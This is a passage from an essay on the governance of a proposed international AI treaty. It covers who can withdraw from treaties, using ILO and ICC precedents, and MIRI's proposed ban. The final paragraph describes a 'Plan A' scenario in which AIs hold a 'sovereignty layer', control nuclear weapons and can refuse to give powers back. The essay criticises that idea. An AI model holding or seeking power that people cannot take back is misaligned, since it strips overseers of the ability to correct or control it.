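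Leaving a treaty takes even fewer people than making one. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a president, prime minister or foreign minister can sign the notice of withdrawal without showing that anyone else agrees. If a president withdrew a country from MIRI's proposed ban when 60 per cent of its people wanted to stay, the whole country, including that majority, could lose its chips and have its data centres attacked.

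A government can end a group's representation by withdrawing, even when the group has its own delegates. When the United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1977, American workers and employers lost their delegates too. The largest American union federation had supported leaving, but the government made the decision. In many countries, a 1976 ILO convention now requires governments to consult unions and employers before leaving a labour convention, though governments don't have to follow their advice.

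National courts and parliaments can do more. In October 2016 South Africa gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled the following February that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice. Burundi also gave notice in October 2016 and left a year later, and its people generally lost the court's protection against later crimes. An AI treaty could adopt South Africa's safeguard by making a withdrawal notice valid only with proof that parliament approved it. The vote would also give the other parties some warning, but the requirement wouldn't stop a president who controls parliament.

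People who dislike a treaty can't withdraw from it as a state can while their government stays in. In a democracy they can try to elect a government that will leave. Elsewhere they can emigrate, if another country admits them, but moving wouldn't help much under MIRI's ban, which extends to countries that never joined.

Under Plan A, governments might eventually lose the power to leave as well. Alexander describes a point around 2040 when governments are confident that their AIs are safe and hand them what he calls the "sovereignty layer". People would still decide ordinary policy, but AIs would control the nuclear weapons and have the final say over anything that could break the deal. This would remove the danger of a dominant state withdrawing. Erman and Furendal conclude that handing certain kinds of political decisions to AI would damage legitimacy, and this looks like one of the clearest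 cases. If people later regretted the handover, neither they nor their governments could take the powers back unless the AIs agreed.
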